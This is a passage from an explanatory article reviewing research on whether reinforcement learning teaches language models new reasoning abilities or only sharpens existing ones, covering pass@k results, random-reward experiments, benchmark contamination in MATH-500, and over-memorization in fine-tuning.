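| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first two columns of scores show the same kind of overfitting that researchers had measured in mazes and CoinRun. Up to step 150, the model improved about equally on training problems and new ones. Over the next 300 steps, it gained 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the new ones. Because its score on new problems still rose, the extra training was mostly wasted rather than harmful for someone who asks a question once.

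Yue and colleagues base their main claim on the last column. The fall from 69.1% to 63.9% is about 43 of the 821 new problems, which the trained model no longer solved even once. On the 2024 AIME contest, a related trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and the base model solved those 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more often but doesn't give it fundamentally new ones.

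A model given hundreds of attempts may reach a correct answer by luck, so the researchers read the working for the hardest problems. They found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 school maths problems that the base model rarely solved. The pattern also appeared in coding, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

A fall in pass@256 is different from brittleness. A model that answers correctly three times in ten instead of once is more dependable for most users, who can't tell which of 256 answers is right. The lost solutions matter when a program can check every attempt, as it can with formal proofs. They could also matter when a task changes, because a model with fewer approaches may have none that still works, but pass@k does not test this.

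### Can the training add a new ability?

In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia replied that most reinforcement learning runs had been too short. They trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved some problems its base model failed no matter how many attempts the base model was given. If so, the limit that Yue and colleagues found comes from particular training runs. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would overcome it.

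*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports parts of both positions. It examined 29 school maths problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts, and got 23.5% of single attempts right. When the researchers continued a training run for 2,000 steps after it seemed to have levelled off, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even on a measure that made allowances for formatting. Short training therefore mostly brought out existing abilities, while longer training modestly improved reasoning.

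*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a sequence of suitable problems can teach a model to solve problems it could never solve at first. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested the idea with models whose entire training the researchers controlled. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 by up to 42% on tasks slightly harder than those in pretraining. It brought no gains on tasks that pretraining had already covered or on tasks that were much too hard.

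The line between sharpening an ability and adding one may also be less clear than the dispute suggests. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves small sub-skills, which the model can then combine into solutions it could not produce before. On a 20-step problem, a model that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly fail. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves the problem 12% of the time. The ability to solve the problem is then new in practice, even though the model had every sub-skill from the start.

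### Rewards handed out at random

Some of the reported gains from reinforcement learning may not be improvements in reasoning. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's specialised maths model, with rewards that carried no useful information. Rewarding answers at random raised its score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, and rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers. Llama and OLMo models, which come from other developers, gained little from the useless rewards or got worse.

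They argue that useless rewards can strengthen a habit the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its working as a computer program, although it cannot run the program. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it did not. Training with useless rewards raised the share of answers written this way from 65% to over 90%.

Shao and colleagues trace the consistent effect of random rewards to a limit in the training method that discourages a token's probability from moving too far in one update. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the limit is 20% of the starting probability in either direction. For a token that starts at 85%, the lower limit is 68% and the upper limit is 102%. Falling below 68% triggers a push upwards, but a probability can't exceed 100%, so the upper limit never triggers a push downwards.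 Over many updates, tokens that were already likely become more likely.

Wu and colleagues agree that this happens, but argue that it mainly brings out memorised answers. To test for contamination, they gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the unfinished problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025, after the Qwen model, Qwen's rate of exact completion fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the model had been trained on many of the MATH-500 problems, since skill at maths does not help in guessing the exact wording of a question.

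To run a clean test, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions with random numbers and up to 20 operations. They used 700 problems for training and 300 for testing, at lengths of five and ten operations. Since the answers were often long decimals, near misses earned partial credit. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and passed the untrained model's best score from 16 attempts. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain, and with reversed rewards, performance collapsed.

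The clean test shows that correct rewards can improve a skill without leaked answers. It is weaker evidence that leaked answers explain the gains on MATH-500, because long arithmetic is a different task, and writing the steps as a program may help less with it. Shao and colleagues' results on the 2025 AIME contest are also relevant, because its problems are newer than the models. Useless and weak rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

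According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the dispute was still open in October 2026 because the studies differ in their prompts, models and training limits. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that useless rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic task, so the effect is not confined to Qwen. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studied random rewards with training problems that its researchers believe Qwen2.5-Math had not seen. This does not rule out contamination, because memorised test problems can raise a score whatever the training problems are.

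The starting score can also be misleading. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when the prompt used the standard chat format, which the models had not learned. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning came from learning that format, and a plain prompt produced a similar score without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat its starting model when the starting model is given a good prompt. The later version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends a run with useless rewards as a routine control.

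Contamination also complicates Yue and colleagues' result, since they relied largely on Qwen models and their tests included MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME. A base model that has memorised an answer will probably produce it at least once in 256 attempts, which would make reinforcement learning look less useful than it is. But contamination cannot explain the whole pattern. The Qwen models could almost never complete the maths problems in the Minerva set when given the first 60% of each one. A larger Qwen base model still solved about 9% more of these problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each.

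### Practising for too long

A model can become more sensitive to its prompt while its test score barely changes. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on worked maths solutions. The model scored 75.6% on GSM8K after three passes through the data and 76.4% after ten, but after ten it assigned much lower probability to correct solutions written in a different way.

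The researchers then added harmless openings such as "Today, we'll work through this problem together and find a clear solution." Across four openings, the score fell by an average of 1.5 points for the model with three passes and 4.0 for the one with ten. On six unfamiliar maths and science tests, the model with ten passes scored 2.1 points lower on average, though it did slightly better on one.

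The effect is small. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, which gives each score a margin of error of about two points. The model trained for ten passes did worse with all four openings, but these are not four independent results because the openings were attached to the same questions. The experiment tested only imitation training, so it provides no direct evidence about reinforcement learning. It does show why a developer who watches only the test score could miss growing brittleness, as could happen with maze agents whose training scores were all perfect.

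### Starting from text and starting from nothing

Reinforcement learning agents in Atari and Go were not limited by earlier knowledge, and they discovered strategies that no person had shown them. Yue and colleagues argue that language models cannot easily do the same, because the pretraining that makes early success possible also keeps most attempts close to what the model would have written before reinforcement training.

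*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) shows this effect in small models trained from scratch on records of a puzzle game, in which the player sometimes gave up on a failing approach and switched to another. Reinforcement learning generally made the models more adaptable, so that they switched more often when it helped and less often when it did not. But when switching was rare in the records, the models did not discover its value and became more rigid, switching even less after training.

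The starting point matters in larger models too. *Player-1* (2026) describes reinforcement learning across sixteen artificial game environments and includes Minecraft among its tests. A model that had first learned from example play went from 17.7% to 51.7% success in Minecraft over 100 training steps. The same base model without that preparation went from 12.7% to 16.7%.

Pretraining changes the likely cause of a failure. A3C had no pretraining, so its trouble with the raised paddle in Breakout could come from a lack of experience. A language model that keeps calling a tool by its old name was pretrained on many descriptions of renamed software, and its prompt contains the new name. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the model handled the new names better before reinforcement learning, so the training had weakened an ability that came from pretraining.

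Pretraining also makes it harder to attribute progress to reinforcement learning. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled disguised names in planning tasks far better than DeepSeek-R1 did. More varied reinforcement learning could explain the improvement, but so could better pretraining, and outsiders cannot test the version of Gemini that existed before reinforcement learning.
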